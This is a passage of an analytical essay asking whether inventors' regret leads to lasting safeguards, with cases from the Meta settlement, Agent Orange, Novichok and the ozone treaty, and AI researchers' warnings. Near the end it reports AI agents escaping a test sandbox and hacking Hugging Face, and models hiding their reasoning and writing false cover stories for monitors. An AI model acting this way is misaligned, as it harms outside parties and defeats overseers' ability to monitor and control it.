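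The first big tests came in March. In Los Angeles, a young woman called Kaley said that she had started using social media at six and that it had worsened her depression and suicidal thoughts. An addiction psychiatrist told the jury that infinite scroll was among the features that could hook young users (Swift, 2026, *Plaintiff's addiction expert faces Meta cross-examination in social media trial*). The jurors found Meta, which owns Facebook, and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent and awarded $6 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, 2026, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*).

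In the same week, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. Raskin had testified there that he could not resist his own invention and had to write software to break the habit. It is hard to say how much his testimony influenced the verdict, because New Mexico also accused Meta of failing to protect children from sexual predators. TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* reported that Meta said it would appeal.

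The companies argue that mental health is too complex to blame on one app. Researchers disagree about how much harm social media does. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in teenagers' well-being. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population. Others, such as the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, think it is a major cause of the rise in teenage depression. Even if the average effect is small, a minority could be seriously harmed, so Kaley's jury may have been right about her.

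### What Meta agreed to

The states' own trial opened in Oakland on 18 August. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, testified that the company's safety tools were "designed to fail" because teenagers had to switch them on. He compared this to having to turn on the air bag before every drive, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Eight days after the trial began, before Zuckerberg had to testify, Meta settled with 47 states without admitting wrongdoing. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

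Instagram and Facebook must now limit users under 18 in those states to a combined two hours a day and block them from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a "ban" on showing these users Like counts. Meta (2026) says it will hide the counts "by default", and the privacy group EPIC describes the term the same way. Either way, teenagers will no longer automatically see the counts on their own posts, so the change goes further than Instagram's 2019 trial.

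A law might not have achieved this. In 2025 a federal appeals court blocked, on free speech grounds, the part of a California law that required platforms to hide Like counts from minors by default. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some critics object to the settlement because it let the states obtain by agreement what they could not constitutionally have imposed. In Congress, a child safety bill passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 but stalled in the House.

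The Meta settlement does not restrict infinite scroll. Teenagers will see prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and they will be able to turn off autoplay or choose a feed without personal recommendations. Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute says in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026) that very few people change such settings. Matthew Lawrence, another expert in the piece, worries that the independent auditor will check whether Meta has installed the tools rather than whether teenagers use the apps less compulsively. Cooper thinks the auditor could still measure harm if the states insist on it when they draw up the work plan.

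The money is also unlikely to change Meta's business. About $12.7 billion is guaranteed over ten years, or roughly 0.6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. The other $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments. If they do, the daily limit will fall to one hour per app and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

Most terms last ten years, though the time limit and the night block last only five unless the rivals join. The settlement is too new to judge, but it could become a lasting safeguard because courts can enforce it no matter who runs Meta.

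### Europe, Britain and Australia

Social media companies are funded by advertising rather than public grants, so no funder could set conditions for them, and governments had to use regulation. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to users' well-being, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. In 2024 TikTok withdrew a scheme that gave European users points for watching videos, after the European Commission opened a case under the act. This is one of the few times a regulator has stopped an addictive feature soon after its launch. In February 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations broke the law, and said the company might have to disable infinite scroll over time. TikTok disputed the finding.

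Britain started with data protection. Its children's code, which companies had to follow from September 2021, exists largely because of Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords who had never worked for a platform. Shortly before the deadline, YouTube switched off autoplay by default for under-18s, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening. Bereaved parents then pressed for the Online Safety Act of 2023. One of them was Ian Russell, whose daughter Molly died at 14 after seeing large amounts of self-harm material. The act's main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, but they deal more with harmful content than with features that keep children scrolling.

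Australia restricted children's accounts rather than features such as infinite scroll. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. By mid-January they had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure shows some compliance, but it doesn't show how many children opened new accounts or gave a false age. The Conversation's *The 5 simple tweaks to make social media less addictive* calls the ban hard to enforce and recommends removing infinite scroll and giving feeds a clear bottom instead. Parents' campaigns, newspapers and Haidt's book on teenage anxiety did more to bring about the ban than any designer's apology. Raskin welcomed the spread of such bans to other countries, although they leave infinite scroll, his invention, unchanged.

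### Who gets a hearing

In her 2020 essay *The Prodigal Techbro*, the Irish writer Maria Farrell objected to the welcome that repentant insiders receive. She pointed out that the prodigal son in the Bible loses everything before he comes home, while these men kept their money and connections and immediately became moral authorities. People who had criticised the industry all along struggled for funding and attention. Farrell did not want to turn the repentant insiders away, but she thought they should share their platforms with those critics.

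The history of the retweet supports Farrell. In June 2014, two months before Gamergate, Shafiqah Hudson and other Black women on Twitter exposed a network of fake accounts impersonating Black feminists. They documented the accounts themselves, with little help from the company. Five years later, Wetherell's regret about similar abuse made headlines.

Insiders can reply that they know things outsiders can't. Parker could say that Facebook's designers were exploiting a weakness on purpose, which a critic could only suspect. But this defense works much better for Haugen and Béjar than for most of the repentant designers. Haugen brought documents that a court could examine, and Béjar could describe what he had told executives about teenagers' experiences on Instagram. Rosenstein and Pearlman mostly described how Likes made them feel, which any user could have done.

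## Does regret produce safeguards, or does something else?

Infinite scroll stayed in use despite Aza Raskin's regret over inventing it, and much of the evidence against Meta came from Frances Haugen, who was not an inventor. Both examples come from social media, so they can't show whether this pattern is typical. Four more cases help test whether regret produces safeguards, because in some of them an inventor's regret changed little, and in one a ban came without it.

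### Galston and Agent Orange

While working on his doctorate in 1943, Arthur Galston studied a compound that made soybeans flower earlier and, in large doses, killed plants. According to the University of Illinois College of Liberal Arts & Sciences' *Arthur W. Galston* (2004), Agent Orange, the main defoliant of the Vietnam War, was "modeled, in part" on this compound. The link may be looser than that, since *From Charles and Francis Darwin to Richard Nixon* (Meselson, 2017) traces the defoliant's two ingredients to other people's work and never mentions Galston. Days after the United States entered the Second World War, the Chicago botanist Ezra Kraus proposed spraying Japan's rice crops and forests, and by late 1945 an army research programme had tested about a thousand substances. The army would probably have had its defoliants without Galston. He still felt responsible, and late in life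 he attributed his long campaign to a guilt complex, which is close to agent-regret.

In 1966, Galston wrote a petition to President Johnson against the spraying of herbicide in Vietnam, but the military sprayed more. Between 1966 and 1969, it sprayed nearly 80 per cent of the 73 million litres it used in the war.

A laboratory study succeeded where the petition had failed. Researchers working for the National Cancer Institute found that one ingredient of Agent Orange caused malformations in the young of mice and rats. In October 1969 Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later wrote the history, took the unpublished report to President Nixon's science adviser. The adviser telephoned the Deputy Secretary of Defense in front of Meselson, and they restricted the chemical that day. Dow, which made the chemical, blamed an impurity, dioxin. But a much purer batch still caused birth defects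 in mice, and the Pentagon cancelled Agent Orange in April 1970.

With strong support from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military went on destroying crops with a different chemical. That August, Meselson and a physician, John Constable, flew over a sprayed valley with an officer who told them it grew food for the enemy. Back home they checked his evidence against photographs and an army handbook, and found that all of it was wrong or misinterpreted. They wrote to the American ambassador and the commander in Saigon, who reviewed the programme and decided to end it. The last mission flew in January 1971.

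Congress made the change harder to reverse. *The Invention of Ecocide* (Zierler, 2011) describes how scientists persuaded a Senate committee, over the Pentagon's objections, that the 1925 Geneva Protocol on chemical and biological warfare should cover herbicides. The Senate consented to the protocol only after the Ford administration promised to give up herbicide warfare as a matter of policy. In April 1975 Ford issued an order renouncing first use of herbicides in war, except on and around American bases. The order appears to still be in force.

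### Mirzayanov and Novichok

Vil Mirzayanov worked at the secret Moscow institute that developed the Novichok nerve agents, and was once in charge of keeping its secrets from foreign spies. According to The Daily Beast's *Sorry I developed the weapon that poisoned a Russian spy*, the work weighed on his conscience as the Cold War ended. In 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, exposed the programme in a Moscow newspaper. The Citizen reports that the authorities held him for several days in Lefortovo prison and dropped the case against him in 1994 after international pressure.

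He spoke out at a good time, a few months before governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. But according to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Western governments knew about the Novichok agents by the 1990s and did not try to have them listed, because they feared exposing their sources and drawing other countries' attention to a new class of weapon. The convention's schedules, the lists of chemicals that members must declare to inspectors, therefore left the Novichoks out.

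In March 2018 someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. That summer Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with Skripal, died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. By October Canada, the Netherlands and the United States had proposed that the convention list two families of agents that Mirzayanov had described in a book. Russia objected and made its own proposal, then dropped the most disputed part. The convention's members approved both proposals on 27 November 2019, as OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) records.

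The convention had always prohibited using any toxic chemical as a weapon, so the listing, which took effect in June 2020, mainly added duties to declare stocks and accept inspections. About ten weeks later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an unlisted Novichok, according to the Arms Control Association. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) points out this weakness of lists and suggests that members reaffirm the general prohibition. Members have also punished Russia diplomatically. In November 2026 it again failed to win a seat on the Executive Council of the organisation that runs the convention, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti.

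Mirzayanov apologised to Navalny for taking part in "this criminal business", according to The Moscow Times' *Novichok Creator Apologizes to Alexei Navalny* (2020). Leonid Rink, who Russian state media say also worked on the programme, replied that Mirzayanov was an ordinary chemist who had nothing to do with creating Novichok. Whatever Mirzayanov's role, his disclosure came 26 years before the Salisbury poisoning, and governments that already had the facts waited for an attack before acting.

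### Kalashnikov's letter

For most of his life, Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47 assault rifle in 1947, blamed others for the deaths it caused. "I sleep well," he said in 2007, and he held politicians responsible, according to MPR News' *AK-47 designer Mikhail Kalashnikov dead at 94* (2013). But he later wrote to the head of the Russian Orthodox Church that "my spiritual pain is unbearable" and asked whether he was responsible for the people his rifle had killed, according to Sukhov's *Kalashnikov Repented Over AK-47 Deaths to Patriarch, Report Says* (2014). WGBH's *Kalashnikov suffered remorse over rifle he invented* (2014) dates the letter to May 2012, though other reports say April 2013. The Patriarch comforted him and praised him as a true patriot, a church spokesman said in Fox News' *AK-47 designer Mikhail Kalashnikov wrote repentant letter to church before his death*.

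No safeguard seems to have followed the letter. In April 2013 the United Nations adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers rifles, but that was nine months before a newspaper published the letter, and Russia has not joined. By December 2014 the rifle's manufacturer was promoting itself with the slogan "protecting peace", according to *Russian firearms manufacturer Kalashnikov gets a makeover* (2014).

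### The ozone treaty

Thomas Midgley developed Freon to make refrigerators safer. Early models used sulfur dioxide or ammonia, which could poison a household if they leaked, and a General Motors executive asked him to find something better, according to Salem Press. In 1974, long after Midgley's death, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the class of gases that includes Freon. Neither had helped to make CFCs. Their warning met widespread scepticism, according to UNEP, the UN's environment agency.

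The manufacturers opposed regulation at first. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of the world's supply, but it had identified a replacement by 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. The Rapid Transition Alliance argues that producers developing a substitute realized they could profit from a ban, and DuPont backed the draft treaty.

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, according to *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013). DuPont's support for the treaty did not come from remorse. In 1988 its president was still telling the US Senate that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", BBVA OpenMind reports. The company changed course within weeks and said it spent $500 million on substitutes over the next few years, according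 to MIT Technology Review.

Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol, which has ended 99 per cent of the world's production of ozone-destroying chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). The protocol has also survived a serious violation. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising again and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the authorities there cracked down.

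### The cases side by side

The table lists these four cases alongside the earlier ones. In the last column, "yes" means the safeguard passes all three tests: it has been enforced, has survived and has stopped somebody powerful.

| Case | Regret or concern | When it came | Who pushed | Point of control | Accident or scandal | Lasting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian control of US atomic energy, 1946 | Concern, some agent-regret | After the first use | Younger bomb scientists | Federal ownership of bomb material | None, unless Hiroshima counts | Yes |
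| World control of atomic energy, 1946 | Concern, some agent-regret | Before the Soviet bomb | Scientists and officials | Uranium | None, unless Hiroshima counts | Never adopted |
| Advice against the hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Concern | Before the weapon existed | Government advisers | Federal money | None | Never adopted |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Concern, Sakharov's partial regret | During testing | Public, scientists, national leaders | Weak, but tests easy to detect | Bikini fallout, 1954 | Yes |
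| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Little regret | After five states had the bomb | Ireland, then the superpowers | Uranium and plutonium | None | Partly: binds mainly states without the bomb |
| Missile defence treaty, 1972 | Concern | Before large systems existed | Scientists, both governments | None | None | No: US withdrew in 2002 |
| Gene-splicing guidelines, 1976 | Concern, later regret at the alarm | Before any harm | The researchers, then NIH | Public grants | None | Partly: little sign of stopping a powerful party |
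| US ban on funding dangerous pathogen research, 2026 | No public regret from the flu researchers | After the experiments | Other scientists, politicians | Public grants | Accidents of 2014, COVID-19 | Too early |
| Limits on heritable gene editing, from 2015 | Concern | Before the first edited babies | Researchers, governments | Approval of trials | He Jiankui, 2018 | Partly: many national laws, but start-ups are exploring it |
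| Restraint on gene drives, from 2014 | Concern, Esvelt's regret over a proposal | Before any release | Researchers | Patents, grants | None | Untested |
| Restraint on mirror bacteria, from 2024 | Concern | Before anyone could make one | Outsiders, then would-be makers | Funding, rare expertise | None | Untested |
| Meta settlement, 2026 | Regret, some of it guilty | After mass adoption | Families, states, a whistleblower | None, so courts | Leaked documents, 2021 | Too early |
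| US renunciation of herbicide warfare, 1975 | Galston's agent-regret | During the spraying | Outside scientists, senators | Military orders, Senate consent | Birth-defect study, 1969 | Probably yes |
| Listing of Novichoks, 2019 | Mirzayanov's regret | Before the known attacks | Governments | Inspection of declared sites | Salisbury, 2018 | No: did not prevent the Navalny attack |
| AK-47 | Late remorse | About 65 years after the design | Nobody | None | None | No safeguard |
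| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | None from the inventor | Warning came before anyone had measured the harm | Atmospheric chemists, governments | A few large producers | Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes |

Regret does not predict the last column well. The ozone treaty lasted without any regret from the inventor, and Kalashnikov's remorse changed nothing. In the other cases marked "yes" or "probably yes", people who regretted their own work were a minority of those pushing for change.

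### When safeguards last

Safeguards have tended to last when

- somebody could withhold something the work needed, or could at least detect violations easily;
- whoever had that power was willing to use it;
- the people who gave something up had an acceptable substitute;
- the rule did not put them behind their rivals.

Early timing, a small field, an accident and fear of the law seem to do more to get a rule adopted than to keep it in place.

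Of the possible explanations for safeguards, a point of control, where someone can stop a technology's supply or use, has the fewest exceptions. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and herbicide missions needed orders from above. Nobody could have cut off the supply of Kalashnikov's rifle, since factories in many countries could make it from ordinary materials. The 1963 test ban is a partial exception. No outsider could have withheld uranium from a superpower, but violations would be easy to detect. Whoever has control must also be willing to use it. Truman could have refused to pay for the hydrogen bomb, but he chose to go ahead.

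Most of the successes also involved substitutes. The superpowers could still test nuclear weapons underground, and the American military could still clear vegetation around its bases. As DuPont's bill shows, substitutes can be expensive as long as someone can sell them. Heritable gene editing is an exception. Most couples at risk can already have their embryos tested, but start-ups are raising money for editing anyway.

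A party with a good substitute no longer badly wants what it gives up, so a safeguard may look strong only because nobody powerful has much reason to break it. General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam, dismissed the herbicide programme to Meselson with an obscenity. The Joint Chiefs lost a programme they wanted, but they might have fought harder to keep it if Abrams had thought it worked.

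Rivalry can block safeguards or help produce them. It defeated the advice against the hydrogen bomb and helped to defeat the plan for world control of atomic energy, because each side feared that the other would get ahead. But it helped the ozone treaty, because American producers preferred a treaty to national rules that would bind only them. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so competitors there could not easily undercut those producers. Meta's settlement is designed similarly, since its limits on teenagers tighten if YouTube and TikTok accept comparable ones.

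Acting early seems to matter less than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. All four of the safeguards marked "yes" or "probably yes" restricted something already in use, and CFCs had been on the market for more than fifty years. The advisers of 1949 objected to the hydrogen bomb before anyone had built one, but failed to stop it. Still, acting early makes restraint easier, which is probably why biologists could pause gene splicing without a law. The restraint on mirror bacteria may become the best evidence for early action, but nobody has yet tried hard to break it.

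A small, cohesive field helps in much the same way. Scientists who know one another can agree on a halt within weeks and notice who ignores it, as in 1974 and again in the flu researchers' pause of 2012. One determined outsider can undo such an agreement, as Joliot-Curie did in 1939 by publishing his neutron measurements and He Jiankui did in 2018. The ozone treaty needed no cohesion among CFC users because it restricted the companies that made the chemicals.

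Accidents and scandals explain a good deal about when governments act. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not change its lists for more than twenty years, then did so within two years of the Salisbury poisonings. The new listing failed its first real test, however, so a shocking event does not guarantee a strong rule. No accident prompted the gene-splicing guidelines. An alarming measurement can have the same effect as an accident, as the study of mice and rats did in 1969. The hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, reported in 1985, probably also helped bring about the ozone treaty, though scientists had not yet proved what caused the hole when governments signed.

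Fear of stricter laws or lawsuits influences companies and professions more than it influences governments. It broke the deadlock at Asilomar, and it presumably influenced Meta, which settled before Mark Zuckerberg had to testify. But the fear lasts only as long as the threat. Once Congress lost interest in gene splicing, NIH quickly relaxed its rules. That was reasonable given the evidence by then, but a profession could also drop a rule that was still needed once the threat had passed.

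### How far to trust the pattern

The table has only sixteen cases, and because most of them are famous, it has some of the same selection bias as the magazine lists of regretful inventors. It probably leaves out most inventors who regretted their work and persuaded nobody. The cases are also not independent. Several of the nuclear cases involve the same people, and Doudna's meeting at Napa copied Asilomar, whose organisers had the atomic scientists in mind.

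The causes also tend to occur together. DuPont had a substitute, a chance to gain on its rivals and a fear of national regulation, and nobody can say which of them was enough. Some entries are debatable too. Counting Hiroshima as the scandal behind the 1946 law, or discounting Ford's order as too easy to revoke, would change the pattern somewhat. The claim that regret alone is not enough is safer, because Kalashnikov's case supports it however one classifies the others.

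### What regret adds

Regret can make people persistent. Galston's colleagues thought his interest in herbicides was something of a mania, and he taught bioethics from 1977 to 2004. Rotblat spent most of his life after Los Alamos campaigning against nuclear weapons. Campaigns need such people, especially when nothing is happening. A scientist who feels personally responsible is perhaps less likely to drift back to ordinary research.

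Regret can also push insiders to reveal what they know. Mirzayanov's institute was so secret that its employees could not say where they worked, his wife told the Los Angeles Times (1992). Without him, the public might have learned of the Novichoks much later. Costanzi and Koblentz note that he had described the families in the 2018 proposal. But his information, like Haugen's documents, was useful whatever his motive.

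Whether regret makes inventors more credible is less certain. Reporters listen to someone who says "I built this", and a confession against one's own interest is easier to believe than a rival's complaint. But opponents can dispute the inventor's role. Rink undermined Mirzayanov's apology without defending the nerve agent, by saying that Mirzayanov had hardly worked on it. Meselson was not open to that attack, because he had never claimed any part in inventing the herbicide he opposed. He had a toxicology report, photographs of a valley and an appointment with the president's science adviser, and these did more to stop the spraying than Galston's guilt did.

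## What do AI researchers say they regret?

Most of the AI researchers who turned against their field's work before 2023 objected, much as Arthur Galston had, that armies, governments and companies were misusing it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known critics today, also worry about misuse, but they are more afraid that AI systems will become smarter than people and stop obeying them.

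### Wiener, Weizenbaum and Redmon

During the Second World War, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on predicting an aircraft's path so that anti-aircraft guns could hit it. Late in 1946 an engineer developing guided missiles asked him for a copy of a wartime report. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic* published his letter in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that after Hiroshima he no longer thought sharing scientific information was always innocent. He did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

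Wiener was worried about the next generation of weapons, but his refusal to provide the report was mostly symbolic. The government owned the report and, as he told the engineer, could supply it. In 1949 it was published as a book that anyone could buy. Wiener came closer to today's worries in *Science* in 1960, when he warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

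Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, published a program called ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. He was shocked that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. His secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. He argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give computers certain jobs, such as a judge's or a therapist's, however well computers could do them. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called the book moralistic and incoherent.

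Weizenbaum expressed regret most clearly about an earlier project, a computer system for banks that he helped design in the 1950s. He told MIT's student newspaper in 1985 that the problems had been so much fun that it never occurred to him he might regret the social side effects. His regret was ordinary rather than guilty, because he had not seen the harm at the time.

Joseph Redmon came nearer to guilty regret. He created YOLO, a fast and popular program for recognising objects in images. In a 2018 paper about it, he joked darkly about what armies might do with such software and noted that the US Navy's research office was one of his funders. In February 2020 he announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research because the military uses and the threat to privacy had become "impossible to ignore". He had seen the problem about two years before he stopped, but he never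 said he had been wrong to carry on. Like Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos, his did little to slow the work. Other researchers released a new version of YOLO two months later.

### What Hinton has said since 2023

Hinton spent about fifty years on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples. He said in *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) that for nearly all that time he thought the brain was better than anything he could build. He changed his mind after a Google language model explained why a joke was funny. He also realised that digital systems have an advantage over brains, because thousands of copies can immediately share what any one of them learns.

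On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* announced that Hinton had left Google and reported, in its own paraphrase, that part of him regretted his life's work. Hinton said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* described him as partially regretting it, but the headline of *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) dropped the qualification. Lazarus met him about ten minutes after the announcement and asked him directly whether he had regrets. "I don't really have regrets," Hinton replied. He explained that the benefits had looked certain and the risks distant, so working on AI had been "a wise decision at the time", even if it turned out to be unfortunate.

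Hinton has given much the same answer ever since. In Stockholm to collect a Nobel Prize in December 2024, he said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but wished he had "thought about safety earlier", according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). In the interview a year later, he again denied guilty regret, though he said he did regret "a bit" that AI was arriving too fast for people to learn to live with it. But Sun also quotes him as saying that the field might have been delayed by only "a week or two" without him.

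That estimate is probably too modest. He kept working on neural networks in the 1970s and 1980s, when most of the industry had given up on them, and one researcher matters more in a field that few others will enter. But several people discovered some of the central methods independently, and chatbots needed computing power and data that other people supplied. If his estimate is even roughly right, he does not meet Scarre's condition for agent-regret, which is that the person played a decisive part in causing the harm.

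His strongest statement came in November 2026. In TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*, he said humanity might have been "better off never developing" AI, though he thought there was still time. This is plainly regret, though tentative. It is about what humanity did, so it doesn't contradict his view that his own decision was reasonable.

Hinton describes the danger of AI much as he did in 2023, but he thinks less time is left. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), he said there was "a significant chance" that AI would exterminate humanity, the same phrase he had used with Lazarus in 2023. In 2023 he thought AI might become smarter than people in "maybe 20 years, maybe five". By October 2026, he thought people had only "a couple of years to adapt", according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026).

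### Bengio's change of priorities

Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, told the BBC in May 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He said he would have put safety ahead of usefulness had he known how quickly AI would develop. Like Hinton, he regretted neglecting the danger but did not say he had knowingly done wrong. In an essay that August, he described how hard it is for researchers to accept that work they are proud of might endanger people. That difficulty may help explain why both men took so long to worry about a problem Wiener raised in 1960.

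Bengio's statements in 2026 are almost entirely about the future. *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026) calls recent cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. In the most notorious incident, in July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week after the essay, Bengio said that humanity was "losing control" and needed guardrails like those on nuclear weapons (*'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, RTL Today, 2026). By November he was worried that society wasn't ready for what was coming (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, CBS News).

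Bengio's concern is still anticipatory, because the catastrophe he fears hasn't happened. But he can cite an attack by AI agents on a real company, while the biologists of 1974 had no accident to point to.

### Why LeCun and Huang disagree

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, but he is not alarmed about AI as they are. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He thinks the July hack was preventable. He argues that the agents did what people had asked and got out because their sandboxes, the sealed environments for testing software, were "leaky and horribly designed".

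Yann LeCun gave further reasons in Seoul in October, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge, and that companies can adjust it to avoid dangerous answers. He also said that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman AI will suddenly appear and take over. He thinks developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft.

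LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have stopped the July hack, but his account should still worry people. If agents do what they were asked and hack another company along the way, their makers have failed to specify what they wanted, which was Wiener's point. His exception for mathematics and software is also large. AI systems are themselves software, and the month after he spoke, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased model.

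His argument from gradual progress is better, since slow change gives people time to notice failures and fix them. Jets became safe this way, though it took decades of crashes and strict regulation.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI companies depend on. He mainly objects to Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, which some reports describe as human extinction and others as the collapse of society. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang called the estimate "not grounded on science" and said such talk does harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college. He also often recalls that Hinton once advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, which was bad advice.

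Huang is right about Hinton's number, since Hinton himself told CNN in August that estimates like his were a "wild guess". But *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang has also said there is a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. His claim is more likely to be right because it covers only a few years, but it is no more scientific than Hinton's estimate.

Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. Constantin quotes him as saying that nobody would get on a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The comparison shows that a rough guess can be enough to act on. It also assumes that people lose little by staying off the bus, which those who expect AI to cure diseases would dispute.

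Huang is stricter than he sounds. He says in *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) that laboratories shouldn't release what they can't control, and that if they can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He supports outside safety auditors. He says that Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verification, that most AI laboratories put 80 per cent into capability, and that this balance will flip. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) presents his position as having hardened since August, when he told laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two positions are consistent if he thinks competent companies can stay in control.

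The main disagreement seems to be about engineering. LeCun and Huang think loss of control comes from bad engineering and that good engineering can prevent it. Hinton and Bengio doubt that anyone yet knows how to do that engineering for systems smarter than people.

### How many researchers are worried?

In late 2023, Katja Grace led a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 per cent. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more. Hinton's guess is therefore higher than the typical one, but a large minority of respondents gave estimates in the same range. Still, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part, so the results may be biased.

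A smaller survey by Severin Field, published in 2025, found that 78 per cent of 111 AI professionals agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried tended to know least about basic AI safety ideas. This could mean that learning about the risks makes people worry, or that people who think the subject is silly don't read about it.

Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, and they measured concern, not regret. The best recent evidence of the mood inside the leading companies is journalism. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many staff no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. The sources also said that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some have hidden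 their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think these problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

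Anonymous interviews can't show what share of the staff is worried, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But employees of two rivals described similar problems, and the replies Mills quotes do not dispute them. Forlini also mentions a *Financial Times* report that some staff at AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm.

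These employees are in a different moral position from Hinton, who can say that he didn't know about the danger when he did his main work. Someone who trains a model in 2026 while believing that it might cause a catastrophe could not say that. If the catastrophe came, they would have grounds for guilty regret, unless there had been good reason to think that staying made things safer.

### Are the warnings advertising?

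Warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is very powerful. In 2023 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues complained that warnings about all-powerful AI were hype that distracted from harm already happening. Huang suspects other commercial motives. He has suggested that some of the warnings are meant to create business for the cybersecurity industry, and Hong quotes him as saying that AI companies are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have".

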